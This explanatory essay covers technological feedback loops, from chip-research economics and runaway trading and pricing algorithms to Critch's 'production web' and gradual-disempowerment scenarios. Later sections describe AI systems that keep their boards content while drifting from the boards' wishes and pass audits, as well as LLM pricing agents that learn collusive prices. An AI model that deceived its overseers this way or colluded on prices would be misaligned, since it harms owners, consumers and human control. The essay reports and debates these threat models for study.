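In Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes two ways a technology can improve itself, which he calls weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball thinks most technologies have developed this way. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and build its successor by itself. As far as he knows, this has never happened. He argues that even people don't do it, because parents don't design their children's brains.

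Chip design is a case of weak recursion, since people decide what to build and software helps them build it. But Ball's distinction is about who does the work and doesn't determine the loop gain. Weak recursion could still accelerate if each improvement made the engineers much more productive, and strong recursion could stall if each generation found the next improvement harder than the last. Predicting whether a technology will accelerate or stall requires measuring how quickly improvements get harder.

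### Eighteen times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

These researchers are partly notional. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that they divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of men with a college degree. The result is the number of people the money could have hired, although the firms also spent some of it on equipment. On this measure, research effort grew by about 6.8 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, while chip density grew by a steady 35 per cent a year (continuously compounded, or about 41 per cent from one year to the next). The growth rate per researcher therefore halved about every ten years.

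A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that this is an odd way to judge researchers, because the later doublings added far more transistors. By the economists' figures, density rose about 3 million-fold over the period, so each researcher in 2014 was adding roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971. Bloom and his co-authors partly concede the point, saying that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But their measure is the right one for judging runaway acceleration, because a process accelerates in this sense only if its percentage growth rate rises.

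### The Jones model

Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, had published a model of this process in 1995. New ideas depend on how many people are doing research and on how many ideas people have already had. Existing ideas can help, by providing better tools, or hinder, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give a version of the model that one can write as

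new ideas per year = θ × S^λ × A^(1 − β)

where S is research labour, A is the existing stock of ideas (for chips, their density), and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The exponent 1 − β is an elasticity, the percentage rise in new ideas when the stock of ideas rises by 1 per cent and research labour stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with research labour fixed, growth speeds up only if this elasticity is above 1. Growth continues at the same percentage rate if the elasticity is exactly 1 and slows if it is below 1.

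For chips, Bloom and his co-authors assume that λ is 1 and estimate β at 0.2, which makes the elasticity 0.8. If the industry had kept its research effort at its 1971 level, each doubling in density would have reduced the growth rate by about 13 per cent. By 2014 chipmakers would have managed about ten doublings instead of the actual 21 or so, and the next doubling would have taken more than eight years.

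### Why a return of 5 was not enough

Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research. When research effort and its results both grow steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of the results divided by the growth rate of the effort. For chips, the ratio is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5, so a lasting 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually makes chips about 5 per cent denser.

Progress in chip technology did not accelerate, even though chips have a far higher return than three areas of AI research for which estimates exist. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report returns of 1.2 to 1.9 for those areas. They argue that any return above 1 would make progress accelerate if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back.

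This is because the threshold of 1 applies only if a 1 per cent improvement in the technology also provides 1 per cent more research. If chips had done this, the elasticity in the Jones model would have risen from 0.8 to 1.8, above the threshold. But people did the research, and making chips denser does not increase the number of engineers.

Better chips could still increase research effort to a lesser extent. Let φ be the percentage by which research effort rises when chips improve by 1 per cent. The loop gain is the return to research multiplied by φ. With a return of 5, the gain exceeds 1 when φ is above 0.2, so a fairly weak link from chips back to research would have been enough for runaway improvement.

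One such link was money, since better chips sold well and the sales paid for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economic loop of this kind alongside the technological one. Measured research effort rose by about 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in density. If better chips had caused all of that increase, the loop gain would have been 5 × 0.2, or 1. Some of the increase surely had other causes, such as a growing world economy and more university graduates, so the gain was probably lower. The supply of people also sets a limit, since another century of growth at 6.8 per cent a year would multiply the research workforce by about 900.

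The other link was better tools, which the economists' measure largely leaves out. They divided spending by wages, which does not account for a dollar buying much more computing each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of research spending went on computing, and that computing improved as fast as chip density. The true research input then grew by 6.8 + 3.5 = 10.3 per cent a year, and the return to research falls to 3.4. The gain of the loop through tools is 0.1 × 3.4 = 0.34, which multiplies growth by about 1.5. Without this feedback, chips would have improved by 23 per cent a year instead of 35.

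If half the spending went to computing, the gain would rise only to about 0.7, because the estimated return would also fall. The calculation assumes steady growth, so it could never produce a gain above 1. The evidence against runaway acceleration is that growth stayed near 35 per cent a year while research effort kept rising.

### How reliable the estimate is

The return depends on whose research is included. Bloom and colleagues tried several measures of research, and dividing 35 per cent by the growth rate of each gives a wide range of returns.

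| Research spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth a year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow, weighted by each firm's share of chip patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel and AMD only, narrow measure | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The last row is the least useful, because Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971 and was bound to grow quickly. Still, every version gives a return well above 1. The estimates assume that λ is 1, but if λ is three-quarters, the estimate of β falls as well and the return stays at about 5.

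Returns in other fields are much lower. For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and his co-authors get 0.27 by simple division and about 0.25 with a more elaborate method, while Bloom's central estimate is 0.32. For corn, the two estimates of β in the working paper imply returns of about 0.14 and 0.22. Cotton is an exception on one of two measures, which shows research into yields becoming more productive. In the Jones model, this would mean that yields could accelerate with no extra researchers, but a flaw in the measurement seems more likely.

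Erdil and colleagues also question whether the data show that research caused the progress. In the American figures, research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent years. They could not statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean extra researchers made no difference. They think a similar criticism applies to the other cases.

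A λ of zero is hard to believe for chips, since transistors do not shrink unless somebody works out how to shrink them. It is more plausible that some of the progress came from research the economists didn't count, such as work on materials in other industries. Bloom and his co-authors reply that outside help would make chip research look more productive than it was, so the true decline in its productivity must be even steeper than they found. This supports their main conclusion, but it also means that the true return to chip research may be below 5.

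### AI in chip design

AI runs on chips, so if AI takes over part of the research, denser chips can run more AI researchers. In 2021 Google researchers described a machine-learning program that could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and Google used it in designing its own AI processors. Other specialists disputed whether it outperformed experienced designers or commercial software. Even on Google's account, it handled only one step in the design.

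How much further AI would have to go depends on φ. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that once AI research is automated, there is about a 65 per cent chance that better chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress, and about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone could. The high return to chip research makes it plausible that chips have the better chance, but the percentages are judgements that Forethought's article supports only with qualitative arguments.

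A loop through chips would also be slow. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI company can use better software in its next project almost at once, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore focus on software as the nearer risk. But they also cite a model in which automating hardware and software research together fast enough could produce an explosion, even though some tasks remained hard to automate.

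### Who directed the industry

People set the goal throughout. Companies planned their research around a target of doubling density every two years, and they could change that target. More recently, chipmakers have focused less on speed and more on saving energy.

A factory repeats a design mistake in every chip it makes. In 1994 Intel offered to replace its Pentium processors after users found that they got some divisions wrong, and it took a charge of $475 million. But the company had time to correct the design, and the faulty chips could pass the error on to the next generation only if engineers missed it.

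Chipmakers could also stop developing new chips. A company that cancelled its next chip would probably lose customers to its rivals, but existing computers would go on working. Designing chips without using computers would be much harder, because no team of engineers could now lay out by hand a replacement for the processors in their own computers.

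## Trading and pricing algorithms: loops that ran away in markets

Each pass through the chip industry's feedback loop took about two years, and people did much of the work. In a market, two rival sellers' programs can keep changing their prices in response to each other without anyone taking part. Several such loops have run away. A single instruction would have stopped most of them, but the people who could have given it weren't watching or didn't know what was wrong.

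### A book about flies

In the spring of 2011 a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he tracked the prices of the two new copies and worked out the rules that set them.

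Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

This is a loop gain above 1, and it doubled the price about every three days. Eisen did not see the starting price, but if it was $100, the price after n rounds was $100 × 1.268ⁿ. It would have passed $11,000 after 20 rounds and $1.3 million after 40. It would have reached its peak of $23,698,655.93 after about 52 rounds (ln(236,987)/ln(1.268)), or between seven and eight weeks.

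Each rule made some sense by itself, but neither firm could have predicted the runaway price from its own rule. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook needed a margin because it did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any mark-up by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent made the price grow without limit. If both sellers had undercut each other by the same factor, the price would instead have halved about every 200 rounds, until one of them refused to sell at a loss.

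On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so its software was still using the old rule. Nobody seems to have lost any money. The price could go so high because raising it only meant changing a number on a web page, which used up no resources.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

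The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster and involved thousands of traders. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, says that the main share indices were already down over 4 per cent that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

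The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago, and each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. A mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 contracts to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program with a target of selling 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The timeline below combines FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* with passages of the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017).

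| Eastern time | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| Early afternoon | Orders waiting to buy shrink to $2.65 billion, from $6 billion that morning |
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, and the price falls another 1.7% |
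| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are down to about $58 million, and the exchange's computers halt trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to rise |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. When they had bought more contracts than they wanted, they sold the excess, often to one another. In those fourteen seconds just before the halt, they added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. Their trades with one another raised the volume, and *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) points out that the fund's program reacted by selling faster.

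Suppose each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading in that minute. For each contract sold, the program would sell another 0.09m in the next minute. The loop gain is therefore 0.09m, and sales grow from one minute to the next if m is above about 11. Fast traders passing each contract among themselves about a dozen times would be enough. The value of m is unknown because the total volume also included trades that had nothing to do with the fund.

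Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so the two groups could absorb only a small part of the fund's order. While the price was falling, the high-frequency traders' purchases were related to price movements in statistically the same way as on the previous days. They seem to have been following their usual strategies, which limited their risk but could not support the market.

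A second crisis hit individual shares. Many trading systems shut down automatically when prices moved too sharply, and their owners had to decide whether to restart them. Some wondered whether the data were wrong, or whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. There were so few buyers that some shares traded for a penny. Others traded at $100,000, because orders reached placeholder quotes that market makers had not expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

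### What caused the crash

The regulators considered the fund's order the main trigger. They could compare it with an earlier sale in which the same fund had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

This explanation is incomplete, because the program sold more than twice as fast after the halt, while the price was rising. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the halt and the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards. The price collapse therefore required a shortage of buyers as well as heavy selling.

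Several critics looked for the cause of that scarcity. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* objected that the regulators had blamed a slow trader for a weakness in the structure of fast markets. It cited the economists Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, give what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy cheap E-minis and sell the equivalent shares. If they stopped, the fund could sell only to buyers already in the E-mini market. CME Group, which had its own reputation to protect, told the SEC that its markets had functioned properly. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

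In 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near Heathrow Airport, with manipulating the E-mini. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, says the complaint alleged that he had modified a standard trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at successive prices. Orders like these make it look as though many contracts are for sale, even if the trader intends to cancel them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied the trading at millisecond level in *The Flash Crash* and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing orders one means to cancel, but his plea does not show that he caused the crash.

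The official account is probably right about the trigger, since the order was exceptionally large and the program ignored price. But this does not show that the fund could have caused the same crash on a calmer day.

### Knight Capital

There is much less doubt about what went wrong at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure on 1 August 2012 to a program that had lost the part that determined when it stopped.

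Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the code and did not test Power Peg again. Power Peg could still run, but it no longer had the negative feedback that stopped it when an order was filled.

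In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending more orders because it no longer counted completed orders. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and lost over $460 million.

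Staff had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails naming Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in time.

After the market opened, senior employees saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The screen was not linked to the router, so it could not stop new orders automatically, and Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

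Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too. The mistake was understandable, because new code is usually the first thing to suspect. Errors had already been accumulating, but the attempted fix spread the fault to more machines. The operators Bainbridge described also had to diagnose a process during an emergency, but Knight's staff had to do it while losing $10 million a minute.

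The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller incident in October 2011, when it traded on leftover test data. It corrected that fault but did not ask whether its other systems had adequate controls. According to an SEC (2013) announcement, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. It neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

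### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. The one that stopped the E-mini checks for cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to a broker to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale may push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. If a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a per cent at the time, the exchange stops trading for five seconds. Traders can add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

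On 6 May the recovery began as soon as trading restarted after the five-second pause. This is good evidence that the pause helped, though we can't rule out from a single event that buyers were about to return anyway. Five seconds is too short for a person to study the market, but long enough for programs to replace orders they have withdrawn. The pause also breaks the loop, because no sale can trigger another while trading is stopped.

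Circuit breakers covering the whole American share market already existed, but the fall was too small to trigger them. In June 2010 the exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades too far from the recent average price. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either side of that average for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

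The effect of these devices is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the same day without them. Whole-market halts took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time without a collapse like that of 2010. On 24 August 2015, however, trading in individual shares and funds paused nearly 1,300 times. Some funds traded well below the value of the shares they held, and arbitrageurs struggled to close the gap while some of those shares were not trading.

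A circuit breaker can also cause the selling it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell first, and their sales push prices closer to the threshold. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators withdrew the system. Some of the selling had other causes, including worries about the Chinese economy, but a badly placed threshold can create positive feedback, as Jenkin's governor did when he made it too strong.

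These devices respond mainly to price, so they do not protect a firm from every failure. Knight's trades coincided with price moves of more than 10 per cent in 37 shares, but a share can move that far over 45 minutes without moving 10 per cent in any five-minute period. A limit on the firm's own orders would have stopped the router much earlier.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Economists also worry that pricing software could gradually settle on prices that are too high without anyone telling it to, which would be harder to notice than a sudden crash. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in a simulated market, using a simple method called Q-learning.

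In their main experiment, two firms sold similar products and each let a program choose between 15 prices, again and again. The program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. After each round it updated the entry for the price it had just chosen:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

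Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. At first the program often tried prices at random, and later it nearly always chose the price with the highest estimate. The two programs could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation.

The programs typically ended up earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over normal competition. For example, if each firm would earn $100 by competing and $150 by colluding perfectly, each program would earn $135 to $145. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, and had not simply failed to learn how to compete.

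The programs learned very slowly. The main experiment took about 850,000 rounds on average, or over 2,300 years at one price change a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but a real rival might behave differently from the simulated one. Program design also matters. In work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, programs that also estimated what they would have earned at prices they had not charged ended up much closer to competitive prices. Adding competitors also moved prices closer to competitive levels, though with four firms the programs still earned more than half of the extra profit.

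The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Assad, Clark and colleagues could not see which stations used pricing software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020) they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how it responded to rivals. Where a station had one nearby competitor, margins rose by about 28 per cent if both appeared to have adopted the software. Margins did not rise if only one had, or if a station had no local competitor. The rise began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs learning over time.

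The stations without competitors are an important comparison, because software that merely estimated demand better should have raised their margins too. But the researchers had to infer from stations' behaviour which ones used the software, and they could not observe what the programs had learned. Software can also raise prices without learning to collude. If one station is known to match every price cut within minutes, its neighbour gains little by cutting. Brown and MacKay showed in a theoretical model that simple pricing rules can keep prices above the competitive level in this way.

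Language models need far less practice than Q-learning to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave competing pricing agents written instructions to seek long-run profit, and agents running on GPT-4 reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The agents' written plans referred to avoiding price wars, and changing those plans changed the prices the agents set.

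This greatly weakens the objection about speed, but the experiment simulated a small market in which the competing agents used the same model. Real firms use different software, sell many products and face customers whose demand changes. It is more worrying that an employee could write an ordinary instruction about profit and get prices close to a cartel's without knowing that the wording had made a difference.

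### RealPage

The most prominent American case about pricing software involves a more familiar kind of coordination. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it confidential information about their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. RealPage replied that landlords could reject its recommendations and that the software also recommended rent reductions.

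In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The company agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents, and to train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

How much the software raised rents is uncertain. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that it cost tenants in affected buildings an average of $70 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence of coordinated pricing, but also found that landlords using the software lowered rents more readily when demand was weak. Some of the software's effect therefore came from responding to the market faster.

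The settlement deals with shared data, so it would do little about programs like those in Calvano's simulation, which saw only public prices. American law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement between competitors. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the hotels did not share confidential information through it. If two programs independently learn to keep prices high, it may be impossible to identify any agreement.

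### Warnings about AI in trading

Financial regulators are considering whether learning programs could bring both problems into trading. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such programs might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also warned that many firms using the same models or data might take similar positions and then sell at the same time. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring firms' use of AI. A British parliamentary committee criticised the country's regulators in January 2026 for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

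These warnings rest mostly on theory and simulation. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated trading programs that learned to hold back from competing with each other, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. In some conditions the programs held back because they had learned to punish each other for trading aggressively, and in others because they had learned badly, giving up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky results. An investigator could not tell from profits alone which had happened.

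### Fast failures and slow ones

In the fast failures, each firm set its own program's goal and could change it at will, but nobody set a goal for the programs combined. No single trader could have changed how the E-mini market behaved as a whole. The exchange came closest to having that control, because it could halt trading for everyone at once.

The errors grew at very different speeds. The book price took about three days to double, so a person checking once a week could have caught it long before it reached a million dollars. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but spent them looking for the fault, and traders in the flash crash had only a few minutes. None of these loops improved the programs in them. A higher book price did not make the sellers' software better at setting prices, and the E-mini's loop stopped as soon as the exchange paused trading. Stopping was also cheap compared with the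 damage. Disconnecting its router would have annoyed Knight's customers but cost the firm far less than $460 million. Knight needed somebody with the authority to disconnect the router first and find the cause afterwards.

Where prices drift upwards, a firm sets the goal of profit but may not know how its program pursues it, and customers have no say in that goal. Errors grow slowly, over about a year at the German petrol stations, but they may last longer than a crash because nobody can observe what the competitive price would have been. Learning programs use their results to improve their own pricing, so this loop is stronger in that respect than the booksellers' loop. It still has a limit, because a firm's profit falls if it raises its price far above the monopoly level.

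A petrol company or landlord can switch off its pricing software in a day, but the higher margins give it a reason not to. That leaves regulators to stop the process, and they first have to show that prices are too high and then that somebody broke the law. Fifteen months passed between the government's lawsuit against RealPage and the proposed settlement, while tenants kept signing leases.

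## Companies run by AI: the argument that competition removes human direction

Pricing software takes over one decision, and a firm's managers still make the rest. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, considered what might happen if competition pushed companies into handing over nearly all of them. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told several versions of a story in which people lose control of the economy, and eventually die out, although no person or machine planned it. ("Multipolar" means that many companies or states have powerful AI, and not just one.)

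### The production web

The main version runs as follows:

1. Software companies sell AI "management assistants" that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
2. Firms that automate their management close deals faster. Firms that keep people in charge lose business, so they copy their rivals or shrink.
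3. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web. In time it can run without outside suppliers, and within a few years it replaces nearly all its workers, with generous severance pay.
4. People get plenty of goods at very low prices. But the firms stop using banks, because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely placate them.
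5. By the time people agree that the companies are harmful, they rely on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies no longer have to please anybody, and they use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

Nobody in this scenario chooses to remove human direction. A manager who lets software direct the staff makes a sensible decision for her own firm, and so does the rival who copies her. Competition law is little help, because it is based on whether consumers are worse off, and these companies sell good products cheaply.

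In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules. The fastest version reaches its crisis in little more than a year. It ends with factories that each build five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become 60 million in ten days if materials lasted. This version involves runaway acceleration, but people also lose control of the economy in the slower versions, which don't.

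### A process that outlasts its participants

Critch calls competitive pressure of this kind a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a pattern that continues whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. Someone at the back may end up leading, but the group still arrives. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one member.

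Such a process lasts because negative feedback corrects departures from it. In the production web, a company that brings back human approval becomes slower and loses business until it drops the approval or closes. Watt's governor also works by negative feedback, but here the feedback holds the economy to a course that nobody set. Repairing or shutting down one company's AI would change little, because a competitor would take that company's place. Critch recommends agreements that reduce the pressure on all companies at once, alongside work on individual AI systems. He adds that some processes of this kind are useful, such as the routines of organisations that run dangerous equipment with very few accidents.

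In a review published with Critch's post, a reader objects that Critch assumes companies nearly always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to dealing with machines. Examples from earlier industries support this objection. AT&T took decades to replace its operators, and the Eastern Railroad was still badly run thirty years after the Western had reorganised. But weak competition might only delay the production web without changing its outcome.

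### Who would get the profits

In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that the story does not explain what happens to the shareholders. If a company's AI serves them, it will automate everything it can, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any of them. It will then hand over the proceeds or spend them as the shareholders wish, including on food and clean water if those run short. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but not why the gains stop reaching anyone. Christiano argued that this would happen only if the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what its owners want.

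Owners who spend some of their gains might still fall behind those who reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income its owner saves, then by the time the economy has grown G-fold, her share of it has changed by a factor of

G^(s/S − 1)

where s is the fraction she saves and S is the average. In Christiano's example, she saves 95 per cent, the average is 99 per cent and the economy grows 10,000-fold. He estimated that she would lose about half her share. The formula gives a loss of just under a third, which helps his case. But suppose she saves 25 per cent, which he gave as the world's savings rate, while automated companies reinvest almost everything. She becomes ten times richer, but her share of the economy falls by 99.9 per cent. She can live very comfortably and have almost no influence over what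 the economy produces.

In his own answer, Critch imagined a board that meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board accepts this because its rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

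He also treated alignment as a matter of degree. If an AI preserves 99.99 per cent of what its owners want at each step, and the losses compound, about 37 per cent is left after 10,000 steps and practically nothing after a million. This assumes that nobody corrects the losses, but in Critch's story the boards have given up trying to correct them.

Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board content while drifting from the board's wishes is a standard example of misalignment. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as misalignment, and the rest is largely about how much supervision slows a company down. If a board needs two days every three months to check its AI, a rival that skips the check saves about 2 per cent of its time. But if every large contract has to wait two days for approval while the rival signs within a minute, the supervised company may lose most of its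 contracts.

Critch is right only if companies that drop supervision gain enough to displace careful ones before owners or governments step in. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, doubted this, arguing that a handful of governments could restrain companies and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch would also have to explain why automated companies would cooperate with one another better than their owners do. Christiano pointed out that an American manufacturer gains nothing by giving its methods to a Chinese one, whether or not AI runs them.

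Christiano's position requires AI that stays faithful to its owners without constant checking, and he did not claim that anyone could build it yet. He expected many companies to be satisfied with misaligned systems that kept the board happy and passed their audits. He agreed that there was a danger, but thought the way to reduce it was to make each AI do what its owner wants. His argument also offers less to people who own no shares. Another participant observed that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live.

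### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. They argue that people could lose control even if each AI did what its designers intended. In their view, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through voting, strikes and choices about what to buy. The more important reason, they think, is that these institutions cannot work without people. Employers need workers and have to pay them, and the workers spend the money on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator has to consider whether the police will obey.

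AI could weaken this dependence. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to labour. If output starts at 100 and AI makes the economy ten times larger while labour's share falls to 10 per cent, total wages rise from 60 to 100. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because workers are two-thirds better off but receive a much smaller share of output. If labour's share then falls to 1 per cent, wages drop to 10. This becomes absolute disempowerment, in which people who live on wages may be unable to afford land, energy or food because automated businesses can pay more for the same resources. Before wages fall, people might see several years of rising pay and reasonably conclude that all is well.

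Several pressures besides competition also encourage companies to replace people with AI. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but have few such duties for AI. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they invest less in training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

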